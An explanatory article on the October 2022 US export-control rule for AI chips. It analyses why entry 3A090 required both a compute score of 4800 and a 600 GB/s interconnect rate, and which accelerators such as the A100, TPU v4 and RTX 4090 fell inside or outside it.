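# Why the October 2022 US AI chip rule paired a compute threshold with an interconnect threshold

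## AI chips, the links between them, and the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers US export controls. On 7 October 2022 it released a rule (BIS, 2022) that restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making the chips. BIS identified the chips by a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do each second and by how much data it can exchange with other chips each second, and set the threshold for data exchange at 600 gigabytes. A chip needed a licence under the new entry only if it reached both thresholds, so a chip with enormous computing power but slow links did not need one.

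A government worried about a rival's computing power has an obvious reason to restrict chips based on their computing power. The reason to consider a chip's connections as well is less obvious, and BIS gave none in the passages that introduce the test. Explaining it requires some knowledge of how AI chips work and how governments choose the targets of export controls.

### What an accelerator does

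The chips at issue are accelerators, which do a huge number of simple calculations at once. The main processor of an ordinary computer works through a varied list of instructions, a few at a time. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processor, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images by repeating the same calculation for millions of points on a screen. Neural networks, the software behind modern AI, turned out to need similar work, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

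One multiplication or one addition counts as one operation. Manufacturers state a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, called TOPS, or teraflops for floating-point numbers. Each number has a bit length, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to store it. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536. AI works fairly well with numbers this coarse, while physics simulations often need 64 bits.

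Operations on shorter numbers take less circuitry, so the same chip can do more of them per second. NVIDIA (2021) listed its A100, the accelerator at the centre of the 2022 controls, at 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 312 trillion at 16 bits and 19.5 trillion at 64 bits. The rule's compute test multiplies the number of operations per second by their bit length because the number alone means little without the length.

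An accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle when numbers don't reach them in time. Most of those numbers come from the accelerator's own working memory, beside it in the same package, and a chip working alone relies on these transfers. Engineers call this memory volatile because it loses its contents when the power goes off. An A100 moves between 1,555 and 2,039 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, depending on the version.

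Accelerators exchange data with each other when a job is too big for one of them, or would take one too long, and several must share it and swap intermediate results. The A100 can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators. People use the word "bandwidth" for both this traffic and a chip's traffic with its memory, so the two are easy to confuse. They also grow at different rates. The A100's predecessor, the V100, has 900 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 300 of NVLink bandwidth, according to slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government supercomputing centre. With the A100, Nvidia doubled the link speed but raised the memory speed by a smaller proportion.

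BIS excluded traffic with volatile memory from its interconnect test. If it had counted that traffic, the older V100 would have exceeded the 600-gigabyte-per-second threshold through its memory alone, and the test would have done very little to identify chips built to work with others.

### Three levels of linking

The fastest links run inside a single server, which in 2022 typically held four or eight accelerators on a shared board. NVLink carries the data, and a switching chip lets any accelerator in the server reach any other at full speed. NVIDIA (2020) promised in its marketing that the whole server would work "as a single gigantic GPU". The 600 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, 300 out and 300 in.

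Data travels between servers through network cards, cables and switches. A group of servers joined in this way, so that their chips can work on one task, is called a cluster. A100 clusters commonly had one network connection of 200 gigabits per second for each accelerator. A byte is eight bits, so this is 25 gigabytes per second in each direction. Adding the two directions, as BIS did, gives 50 gigabytes per second, a twelfth of the speed of NVLink.

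The most basic of the common links is the PCIe slot, the socket in an ordinary desktop computer that takes a graphics card. The generation current with the A100 carried 64 gigabytes per second, again counting both directions, which is about a tenth of NVLink's bandwidth. Data-centre accelerators use PCIe too. An A100 connects through it to the server's main processor and usually to the network card.

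Of the three links, only the one inside the server came close to 600 gigabytes per second in 2022. Taken literally, the interconnect test measured how fast a chip could exchange data with a few others in the same server, not the speed of the network that joins hundreds of servers into a cluster. Chip-to-chip speed and cluster building were linked as much through the chip market as through engineering, since buyers of servers full of NVLink-equipped chips were often building clusters.

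The largest clusters can count as supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and a hall of about 4,200 square feet with a ten-foot ceiling has roughly that volume. At Nvidia's figure of 19.5 teraflops per A100, a system would need about 5,100 A100s, or about 640 eight-chip servers, to reach the 64-bit threshold. A job spread over that many chips runs quickly only if they spend little time waiting for data from one another.

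### How an export control picks out a chip

US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses are based on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the export control classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Classify your item* that the first digit gives the broad category, the letter the product group, and the last three digits the particular entry. In October 2022, BIS created the chip entry, 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods such as equipment and components. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain 3A090 chips, so a seller cannot avoid the control by shipping the chip inside a server.

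An entry describes goods by their technical parameters. Anyone sending a product that meets them to a destination the entry covers needs a licence. For 3A090, the main destination was China, though much older anti-terrorism controls added Iran, Syria and North Korea. Goods that fall under no entry go into a residual class, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

The entry applies regardless of who the buyer is, so a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory that order the same chip trigger the same licence requirement. Other parts of the October 2022 rule depend on someone finding out who is buying and what for. BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 named Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputing centres, and added a control on goods for supercomputers in China that applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. In the same rule, BIS argued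 that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, makes this information harder to get. BIS was writing about the tools and materials for making chips, but the argument can easily be extended to the chips themselves.

BIS estimated that the new entries for chips and computers would lead to 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and that the supercomputer control would lead to five.

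A list entry, however, can refer only to properties of the object that an exporter or a customs officer can check. A data sheet lists a chip's operations per second, but not whether the chip is "suitable for training a military AI system". BIS therefore had to choose a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the use it was worried about. Any proxy will catch some harmless sales and miss some harmful ones, and much of the argument about the interconnect test is about which of these errors BIS was trying to avoid.

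The review policy turned the licence requirement into something close to a ban. BIS reviews applications to send 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to agree. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the audit office of the US Congress, officials described this as a presumption that applicants must overcome case by case, with justification and evidence. Some lawyers describe such a review as "effectively barring" exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes. The 2022 rule made an exception to the presumption only for chip-making items going to plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS can also change the review policy without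 changing the list of controlled items, as it did in January 2026 when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.

The controls would have achieved little if they had covered only exports from the United States. Nvidia designs its accelerators there, but factories in Taiwan make them. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, the United States fabricated only 12 percent of the world's semiconductors at the time and none of the most advanced ones. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made in other countries using US technology.

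Under the foreign direct product rule that BIS wrote for advanced computing, a chip made abroad falls under US law if it meets three conditions. It must meet the 3A090 parameters, and the seller must know that it is going to China or into equipment bound for China. It must also be the direct product of certain US software or technology, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The plant condition covers a great many chips, because chip factories everywhere use American machines. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a later example of the same kind of rule: the United States restricts the memory chips that Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sell to China, on the ground that both companies use US manufacturing equipment. The two thresholds in 3A090 therefore limited what almost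 any maker of advanced chips, in any country, could sell to China, not just Nvidia.

### The rule's short history and the missing explanation

BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the rule in spring 2022. The two tests were paired by the end of that summer. On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance" (I/O is input and output). Nvidia's competitor AMD also received notice of the new requirements, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported.

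The general rule followed on 7 October. The Federal Register published it on 13 October, and the chip controls took effect on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, so it came into force before the public could comment. BIS told GAO that one reason was to keep buyers from stockpiling. On 17 October 2023, BIS released a revision and announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" from the parameters that identify a restricted chip. The change took effect in mid-November, so the two tests operated together for about thirteen months. The entry itself, 3A090, has remained in use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further control that BIS based on 3A090 in November 2026, which covers data centres outside China that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of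 computing power.

BIS sets out its reasons for the October 2022 rule in a preamble that fills about nine pages of small print. It says a good deal there about the dangers it had in mind, from the design of nuclear weapons to the surveillance of citizens, and about the part that AI and supercomputers play in them. But when it introduces 3A090, BIS describes the chips only as "specified high-performance ICs" (integrated circuits) and moves on to the mechanics of licensing. The thresholds of 600 gigabytes per second for the links and 4800 for the compute score appear only in the amended text of the list, without a derivation. BIS also doesn't explain why a chip had to have both fast links and fast arithmetic to be a concern. It did ask the public "whether a broader or different scope of control is warranted".

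The August notice tied both thresholds to the A100, and 600 gigabytes per second is exactly the NVLink speed that Nvidia advertised for that chip, so officials very probably took the number from an existing product. That explains the number, but not why they measured links at all, when they could have set only a compute threshold at the A100's level. Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be controlled, the direct legal effect of the interconnect threshold was to release chips that the compute threshold alone would have restricted. BIS must have had some idea of what those chips were, and of why slow links made them less worrying in Chinese hands.

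## What the text of the rule tests

The October 2022 chip entry has one operative paragraph, 3A090.a, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security put the data transfer test first. The paragraph covers integrated circuits that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips "and any of the following", then lists four ways of reaching a compute score of 4800. A chip is therefore covered only if it meets the transfer test and at least one of the four compute tests.

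The order of the two thresholds makes no legal difference, because a chip must meet both, but it could mislead readers. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's table of the new classification numbers, described 3A090 only by its transfer rate and referred readers to the rule for the rest. A hurried reader could have concluded that a high transfer rate was enough to bring a chip under the rule.

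### Which data counts

The rule counts the "aggregate" transfer rate over "all inputs and outputs". The A100's NVLink connections to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, and its PCIe connection to the server's main processor carries another 64. The main processor is an integrated circuit and not a memory, so on a literal reading the A100's rate is 664 gigabytes per second. The A100 met the threshold either way, but the PCIe connection could matter for a chip with 550 gigabytes per second of links to other chips, because it would raise the total to 614, above the threshold.

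The exclusion for volatile memories covers only a chip's traffic with its own working memory. The rule counts all other traffic, including traffic with network cards and with flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. But NVLink, which connects accelerators to each other, made up most of the A100's total, so in practice the test came close to measuring only traffic between accelerators.

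The entry also covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the necessary rate. This wording applies to chips without a fixed function, such as the field-programmable logic devices that BIS names, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. It also prevents a manufacturer from slowing an ordinary accelerator's links with a software setting, selling the chip freely and leaving the buyer to reverse the setting. A manufacturer that slows the links to avoid the entry must do so in a way that programming can't reverse.

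### How a chip reaches 4800

The compute score is bit length times TOPS. In a note to the entry, BIS gives the example that 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 teraflops at 16 bits both score 4800. A chip that works at several bit lengths takes the highest of its scores.

| Bits per operation | TOPS needed to reach 4800 | A100's TOPS | A100's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 600 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16 | 300 | 312 | 4,992 |
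| 64 | 75 | 19.5 | 1,248 |

The compute test counts any kind of arithmetic, but the A100 passes it only with the short numbers that AI uses, and then by 4 percent. At 64 bits, the usual length for physics simulation, the chip reaches about a quarter of the threshold.

People often report the threshold as 4800 TOPS, which leaves out the multiplication by bit length. A threshold of 4800 TOPS would have been almost eight times the A100's speed at 8 bits, so the rule would not have covered the A100, the chip on which it was evidently modeled. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of a public briefing by BIS's head of export administration, correctly gave the figure as 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

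BIS wrote four compute tests to cover different ways of building a chip. Paragraph a.1 covers processors that execute instructions, as a graphics processor does. Paragraph a.2 covers digital "primitive computational units", a broad term for circuits that turn inputs into outputs, such as artificial neurons. Paragraph a.3 covers analog and similar circuits. These may represent a number by a signal level instead of binary digits, so they have no obvious bit length, and BIS multiplies their TOPS by 8. For a chip that mixes these designs, a.4 adds the scores together. The notes mention circuits that compute with light and circuits that imitate the spikes of nerve cells. Neither was a serious rival to the graphics processor in 2022, so BIS seems to have wanted a compute test that a new design could not avoid.

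All of these figures are theoretical. The seller assumes that every processing element is running at once, and uses the highest TOPS and transfer rate that the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure". Real programs rarely reach such speeds, but with published figures, all exporters use the same number and can tell whether a chip needs a licence without testing it in a laboratory.

BIS made one exception to the use of the highest advertised figure. Neural networks often contain many zeros, and some accelerators can skip part of the resulting arithmetic. Tables of numbers with many zeros are called sparse, and ordinary ones dense. Manufacturers like to advertise a chip's sparse speed, which can be twice its dense speed, but BIS told exporters to use the dense figure. Otherwise, a chip with 300 dense TOPS at 8 bits could have reached the 4800 threshold with half the ordinary computing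 power of the chips in BIS's example.

### The lower tier uses "or"

In the same rule, BIS added a weaker class of chips to an existing entry, as paragraph 3A991.p. A chip belongs there if it has "any of the following": 8 TOPS or more, or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or more. BIS defined the transfer rate the same way in both entries, including the exclusion of volatile memories, but the entry for stronger chips requires a chip to meet both its performance and transfer-rate thresholds.

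| | 3A090.a | 3A991.p |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 600 gigabytes per second | 150 gigabytes per second |
| Computing | Score of 4800, with bit length | 8 TOPS, whatever the bit length |
| Tests a chip must meet | Both | Either |
| Licence for China under the entry itself | Yes | No |

The two tiers differ much more in computing power than in transfer rate. The lower tier's 8 TOPS at 8 bits would give a score of 64, a seventy-fifth of the strict threshold, while its 150 gigabytes per second is a quarter of the strict tier's 600. An ordinary chip could easily qualify for the lower tier.

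The "and" in 3A090 was probably deliberate. The drafters used "or" between the same two kinds of test for the lower tier, and they wrote the strict tier more carefully, adding the words about programmable rates and the instruction to ignore sparse figures. Kendler also described the restricted chips as meeting the performance threshold and being "also capable" of fast transfers.

Each half of the strict test excludes chips that the other half alone would have covered. A transfer test alone, for example, could have covered chips in network switches, which move a lot of data but need not do much arithmetic. One commenter on the rule asked how to classify a router or switch component that met the 3A090 parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied, a year after the rule, that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. It is harder to see why the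 compute test needed a transfer test alongside it, because a chip with a very high compute score and slow links is still a powerful AI chip.

Such a chip was still subject to some controls. It had far more than 8 TOPS, so it would ordinarily fall into 3A991.p, and a seller could send it to most buyers in China without a licence. The seller needed a licence only for buyers that BIS had restricted by name and for uses it had restricted separately, including supercomputers.

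### The supercomputer control

BIS put the supercomputer control in section 744.23 of its regulations. It covers a wide range of chips and computers, including lower-tier ones, when they are used in a Chinese supercomputer or to operate, maintain or repair one. Unlike the chip entry, it applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no minimum link speed in its definition of a supercomputer. The definition mentions links only in a note, which describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled compute cores" joined by networking technology. When a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect was relevant, BIS answered that the note added no requirement, and that it had in mind machines in one place with a high-speed interconnect "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". It wanted to exclude computers joined over long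 distances through the internet.

In that answer, BIS itself links supercomputers with fast connections. But InfiniBand and Ethernet connect servers to each other, while NVLink, which accounts for most of the A100's result in the 3A090 test, works mostly inside one server.

The capacity threshold is high, equivalent to about 640 eight-chip A100 servers, but the volume limit would hardly constrain a system of that size. The limit is 41,600 cubic feet, which BIS's note describes as racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet on 6,400 square feet of floor, or 400 racks. The owner could spread the 640 servers across all of them, at an average of fewer than two per rack, and still have a supercomputer under the definition.

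A buyer can assemble a system of that size without buying it all from one seller. An order for 50 servers contains 400 A100s, with a combined 7.8 petaflops at 64 bits, less than 8 percent of the threshold. The buyer might stop there or place a dozen more orders with other dealers. One commenter complained to BIS that a Chinese computer could be below the threshold on the day of a sale and above it later, after the operator had "quietly upgraded" it with parts from someone else. By then, the buyer's written statement about the intended use would be out of date. The commenter wanted BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers instead.

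BIS promised to keep adding organisations to its list of restricted buyers, but it left most of the work of checking buyers to sellers. It said it did not expect sellers to collect a statement from every computer user in China, only to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. In a written presentation to BIS's technical advisory committee on information systems in November 2022, Kendler had similarly said that firms should do their own checks on customers. At the October briefing, Kendler had advised asking BIS about a buyer whose computing power was public knowledge but whose floor space was not.

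The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents most of the US chip industry, made a related complaint about the rule's restrictions on supplies to Chinese chip factories. It argued that many suppliers of ordinary commercial goods cannot find out whether a restricted factory will use their products, because there may be several layers of buyers in between. The complaint concerned components and materials for factories, but an accelerator maker that sells through server companies and distributors would face much the same difficulty.

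A test at the point of sale avoids most of these problems. The seller of an A100 needs to know only the chip's advertised figures and whether it is going to China, and both are much easier to establish than the size of a computer that the buyer may not have built yet. The result also stays the same if the buyer expands the system or resells the chips to another Chinese company. BIS forecast far more licence applications under the chip and computer entries than under the supercomputer control, which is consistent with this difference.

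The disadvantage of the chip test is that it treats small buyers like large ones. A hospital that wants a single server with eight A100s faces the same licence requirement as a company buying 640 such servers, although one server has less than 0.2 percent of the minimum capacity of a supercomputer under the rule.

When a commenter asked how 3A090 related to an older entry for computers, BIS replied that the older entry adds up performance across many chips, while 3A090 and its companion for computers, 4A090, use the performance of a single chip. The compute score in 3A090 describes what a chip can do alone, so the transfer rate is the only figure in the entry that concerns how the chip can work with others and could help identify parts for a larger machine. This structure is a reason to suspect that BIS was thinking about clusters, but it is weaker evidence than a statement of purpose would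 be.

### What the definitions left open

Exporters had trouble with both halves of the test. At Kendler's briefing in October 2022, someone asked for a technical contact who could clarify terms the rule left undefined, and was told to submit the question as a public comment. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) complained of "definitional ambiguities" and of classification numbers that were too alike to tell apart.

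One commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the aggregate transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. This was a fair request, because the rule's wording was unclear for chips like the A100. Nvidia advertised 600 gigabytes per second for the A100's NVLink and 64 for its PCIe, and an exporter had to decide whether "the highest value the manufacturer claims" meant the larger figure or the sum. BIS replied, unhelpfully, that it was keeping the transfer rate in the revised 3A090, but the new control parameters it described later in the same document do not include it.

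The chip entry, 3A090, covers a rate of 600 gigabytes per second "or more", but 4A090 covers computers with a chip that "exceeds" the limit. If an A100's rate is exactly 600, the chip is plainly covered by 3A090, but a server containing A100s is arguably not covered by 4A090. If the rate is 664, both entries apply. Kendler treated the entries as matching and said that a computer falls under 4A090 when it contains a 3A090 chip, which is surely what BIS intended despite the difference in wording.

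The complaints about computing were more serious. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another worried that the notes, which count "bit-manipulation operations", could cover almost any data processing. A third noted that programmable chips have no set calculation or communication speed until someone configures them.

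Two people could apply the notes in good faith and get results that differ by a factor of two. BIS defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit running total. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a 32-bit operation, so a chip would need only 150 teraflops to reach 4800, half the figure in BIS's own example.

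The formula for primitive computational units has a similar problem. Under the formula, a unit performs 2*N* − 1 operations each time it updates an output from *N* inputs, and each adjustable weight counts as an input. An artificial neuron that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results therefore counts as having six inputs and performing 11 operations. The ordinary way of counting gives five operations (three multiplications and two additions).

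BIS accepted that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical guide, then decided with its advisory committee to simplify the calculation, and in October 2023 it replaced the score with a more precisely defined one. These faults affected chips near the threshold and chips of unusual design far more than the A100. They also suggest that BIS had not fully worked out its measurements before publishing them, so some phrases may have no subtle purpose. The choice of "and" is stronger evidence of purpose, because it determined which chips needed a licence and the lower tier has the opposite rule.

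The text of a control may not reveal its motive. In a general comment on electronics and computer controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that it was "not possible to infer the reason" for a control level just from reading the entry. The association understood that the government often kept documents explaining each control, and it asked BIS to publish them or at least show them to its technical advisory committees. BIS replied that it tried to share the background and policy goals of its controls with those committees, particularly in closed sessions.

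## Which chips the two tests caught and which they let through

Exporters classified a chip from the figures its maker advertised, so anyone with the data sheets can repeat the calculation. The table applies it to ten chips that were on sale, in use or close to release in late 2022. Following the rule's method, the scores use dense figures and the transfer rates count traffic in both directions. The first transfer column covers a chip's links to other accelerators (or a switch chip's network ports), and the second adds its PCIe connection.

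| Chip | Compute score (threshold 4800) | Links between chips, GB/s | With PCIe, GB/s (threshold 600) | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes |
| AMD MI250X | 6,128 | 800 | at least 800 | Yes |
| Biren BR100 | about 16,400 | 512 | 640 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | about 5,280 | none | 64 | No, fails on transfer |
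| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 600 | at least 600 | No, fails on compute |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 4 (network switch) | none advertised | 6,400 | at least 6,400 | No, fails on compute |
| AMD MI210 | about 2,900 | 300 | 364 | No, fails on both |
| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 200 | 264 | No, fails on both |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 300 | 332 | No, fails on both |

The MI250X's score comes from the 383 teraflops at 16 bits that AMD advertises, and the V100's from the 125 given in Fudzilla's *Nvidia unveils the A100 Tensor Core GPU*. The H100's score is approximate because Nvidia had not settled the chip's clock speed when it announced it in March 2022, according to *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*. No plausible change in clock speed would have brought the score near 4800.

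The scores count 16-bit arithmetic as 16 bits, as in BIS's example. Under a literal reading of the notes, it can count as 32 bits, which would at least double several scores. The A30 and the MI210 would then meet the compute threshold but still fall short of the transfer threshold. Only the TPU v4 would become covered.

### The A100 and the letters of August 2022

The A100 is the only chip in the table right at both thresholds. It scores 4,992 at 8 and 16 bits, and also at 4 bits, where an early Nvidia data sheet lists 1,248 TOPS. The 600 TOPS and 300 teraflops in BIS's examples look like the A100's 624 and 312 rounded down. The next covered chip, the MI250X, is 28 percent above the compute threshold and a third above the transfer threshold.

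The August notice to Nvidia set both thresholds near the A100's level, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the data sheets alone could not rule that out. In its quarterly report for the period to 31 July 2022, Nvidia (2022) disclosed that the requirement also covered the A100X (a card that combines an A100 with a network processor) and any system containing the named chips, including Nvidia's DGX servers.

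The August notice already covered future chips only if they reached both thresholds, so the "and" in the final text of 3A090 six weeks later was not a drafting error. Nvidia's disclosure does not show why officials wanted a joint test. The only reason Nvidia reported was the risk that the chips would go to a military end use or a military end user in China or Russia, which would apply equally to a fast chip with slow links.

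BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022), BIS rarely uses such letters. They let it act quickly and without publishing anything, but they bind only the recipient. Nvidia complained that the requirement might disadvantage it against competitors not subject to it. At BIS's October briefing, a questioner pointed out that the manufacturers who built Nvidia's and AMD's chips into computers had received no letters. Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had sent any, and said that the October rule now governed.

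Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement might affect about $400 million of sales to China in the following quarter, equivalent to about 6 percent of its revenue in the quarter it had just reported. It also warned that the requirement might disrupt its development of the H100, because it extended to technology for developing or supporting the covered chips. SiliconANGLE reported that the government soon authorised the exports needed to continue developing the H100, and allowed Nvidia to fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

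AMD disclosed less than Nvidia. It said the new requirements stopped shipments of its MI250 to China but that it believed its older MI100 was unaffected, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, added the closely related MI250X to the restricted chips. At an engineering conference that August, AMD (2022) gave the MI100's 16-bit performance as 184.6 teraflops, a score of about 2,950. That is below the compute threshold BIS later published, which fits AMD's belief. But AMD's belief would also fit a compute test with no transfer test, so the evidence for a joint test in August comes only from Nvidia.

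BIS seems to have used the A100 as its yardstick again in October 2023, when it dropped the transfer test and added a threshold for performance density, which is the compute score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The new threshold was 5.92, again slightly below the A100's figure. The A100 has a compute score of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, as *All In*, a note on the revision by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out.

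Officials may have had a sensible reason to start from a product. The A100 was the strongest accelerator Nvidia was selling in volume, and a threshold just below it restricts that chip and everything better, but not weaker chips. However, the exact numbers in thresholds chosen this way are poor evidence about engineering. If Nvidia had built the A100 with ten NVLink connections instead of twelve, the transfer threshold might well have been 500 gigabytes per second.

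The A100's data sheet also shows that the transfer rate is only a loose measure of a chip's usefulness in a large machine. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a module for boards with several accelerators and as a card for an ordinary PCIe slot. The card's 600 gigabytes per second runs over a bridge that joins just two cards, far fewer than a cluster contains. But the card and the module have the same rate, and the rule treated them the same way.

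### A gaming card and a network switch

The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exceeds the compute threshold. Nvidia advertised about 660 TOPS at 8 bits, 6 percent more than the A100. Nvidia later listed the card among products over the performance thresholds of the 2023 rule, which is consistent with that figure. But the card has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection carries 64 gigabytes per second, about a ninth of the transfer threshold.

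The most powerful gaming card of 2022 exchanges about 1,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, so it would not have qualified for this exemption if BIS had counted traffic with volatile memory. The card stayed on sale in China because the rule included a transfer test and that test excluded memory traffic. Once BIS removed the transfer test, it had to deal with gaming cards another way.

BIS may have added the transfer test to spare gaming cards, but the timing makes this uncertain. Nvidia released the RTX 4090 on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rule and more than six weeks after the August letter. Nvidia's previous top gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, had a score of about 2,560, so a compute test alone would not have restricted it. If officials were protecting gaming cards in August, they were thinking about the next generation. They might have been, since Nvidia's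 gaming and data-centre chips share much of their design and scores were visibly rising.

The compute test kept network switch chips out of the entry. These chips sit in the equipment that connects servers, where they read the address on each data packet and forward it. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a leading example in 2022, handles 25.6 terabits per second, or 3,200 gigabytes per second in each direction. By BIS's counting method, that is more than ten times the interconnect threshold. But Broadcom advertises no arithmetic speed for the chip, because customers don't buy it for arithmetic.

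The treatment of switches also suggests that BIS included the interconnect threshold in 3A090 only to single out certain accelerators, not to keep fast connections themselves out of China. If BIS had wanted to block fast connections, switch chips and network cards would have been the obvious goods to list, since no one can build a cluster without them. BIS instead left them to the controls on particular buyers and uses. Nvidia, which also makes network equipment, said in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023) that it now needed licences for networking products bound for certain end users and end uses in China.

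### The MI250X and its smaller sibling

The compute test could cover a chip built for traditional scientific work, such as AMD's MI250X, which is a different kind of product from the A100. The MI250X delivers 95.7 teraflops at 64 bits, the number length that physics simulations use, for a score of about 6,125. It would therefore reach the compute threshold on its 64-bit speed alone, which no other chip in the table does. Most of AMD's accelerators at the time went into American and European supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware.

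The MI250X contains two processors on separate pieces of silicon in one package, and BIS counted their performance together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS has added up the performance of chips on a shared circuit board since the original rule, so that a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by splitting a design into smaller parts.

3A090 did not stop a buyer from ordering the parts as separate cards, though. The MI210 is roughly half an MI250X, with one processor instead of two. AMD advertises 181 teraflops at 16 bits for it, so a pair has 362, 5 percent less than an MI250X. According to AMD, each card has three links to other cards, with a combined 300 gigabytes per second. The two processors inside an MI250X exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second. A Chinese company with no connection to a restricted use could buy two MI210s without a licence, but not an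 MI250X.

The paired thresholds did little to stop a buyer from getting the same amount of computing from a larger number of weaker chips. The rule didn't restrict chips below the compute threshold, whatever their transfer rate, so the transfer test made this substitution no harder. That test could only have mattered for a buyer whose work needed a few very fast, closely linked chips. BIS tried to close the gap in 2023 with the density threshold, which covers smaller chips made with the same advanced technology.

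### Chips below the thresholds that trained leading models

The V100 was far below both thresholds, with 42 percent of the required compute score and 55 percent of the required transfer rate. Yet OpenAI had used it to train GPT-3, which set the standard for language models in 2020. By late 2022 the V100 was old, and a buyer would have needed about two and a half of them to match the peak 16-bit arithmetic of one A100. But a company could train a leading model with chips less powerful than those the thresholds covered.

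Google's TPU v4, a newer chip, also fell below the compute threshold of 4800, even though Google used 6,144 of them to train PaLM, one of the largest and most capable language models of 2022. The chip runs at 275 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 4400, about 8 percent too low.

Counting both directions, as BIS did, the TPU v4 has a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, the same as the A100, so it fell outside the entry only because of its compute. Google describes the chip's six links as 50 gigabytes per second each, but that figure covers one direction, as does the 25 gigabytes per second that Google's engineers give for each of the A100's twelve links. Adding up the one-way figures would give 300 and wrongly suggest that the TPU v4 fell below both thresholds. Its status mattered little to exporters, because Google rents out its TPUs through its cloud service instead of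 selling them.

The TPU v4 is also a difficult case for the idea that BIS wanted to restrict all accelerators suitable for large clusters. Google designed it with fast links between neighbouring chips and installed it in groups of 4,096, yet it would have fallen just below the rule's compute threshold. If BIS had chosen its thresholds from a list of cluster chips, it would probably have set the compute threshold a little lower, but it would have had no reason to if it had worked from the A100's data sheet.

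### Why "all inputs and outputs" mattered

Counting the PCIe connection does not change the result for most of these chips, but it does for the BR100, an accelerator that the Shanghai start-up Biren unveiled in August 2022. The BR100 had eight links to other accelerators at 64 gigabytes per second each, for a total of 512, and a newer kind of PCIe connection that carried another 128. The accelerator links alone would have left it below the transfer threshold, even though its compute score was more than three times the compute threshold. The PCIe connection raised its total to 640 gigabytes per second, which met the transfer threshold.

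The result mattered to Biren even though it was a Chinese company selling in China, because it depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chip. Kendler said that the new foreign direct product rule would apply to Chinese designs that met the parameters. BIS also controlled the design files, and CSET explains that a Chinese company that had used US design software needed a licence to send a restricted chip's file to a foreign factory. Factories have no good way to check a design file against the performance thresholds, so they rely mostly on what the customer tells them.

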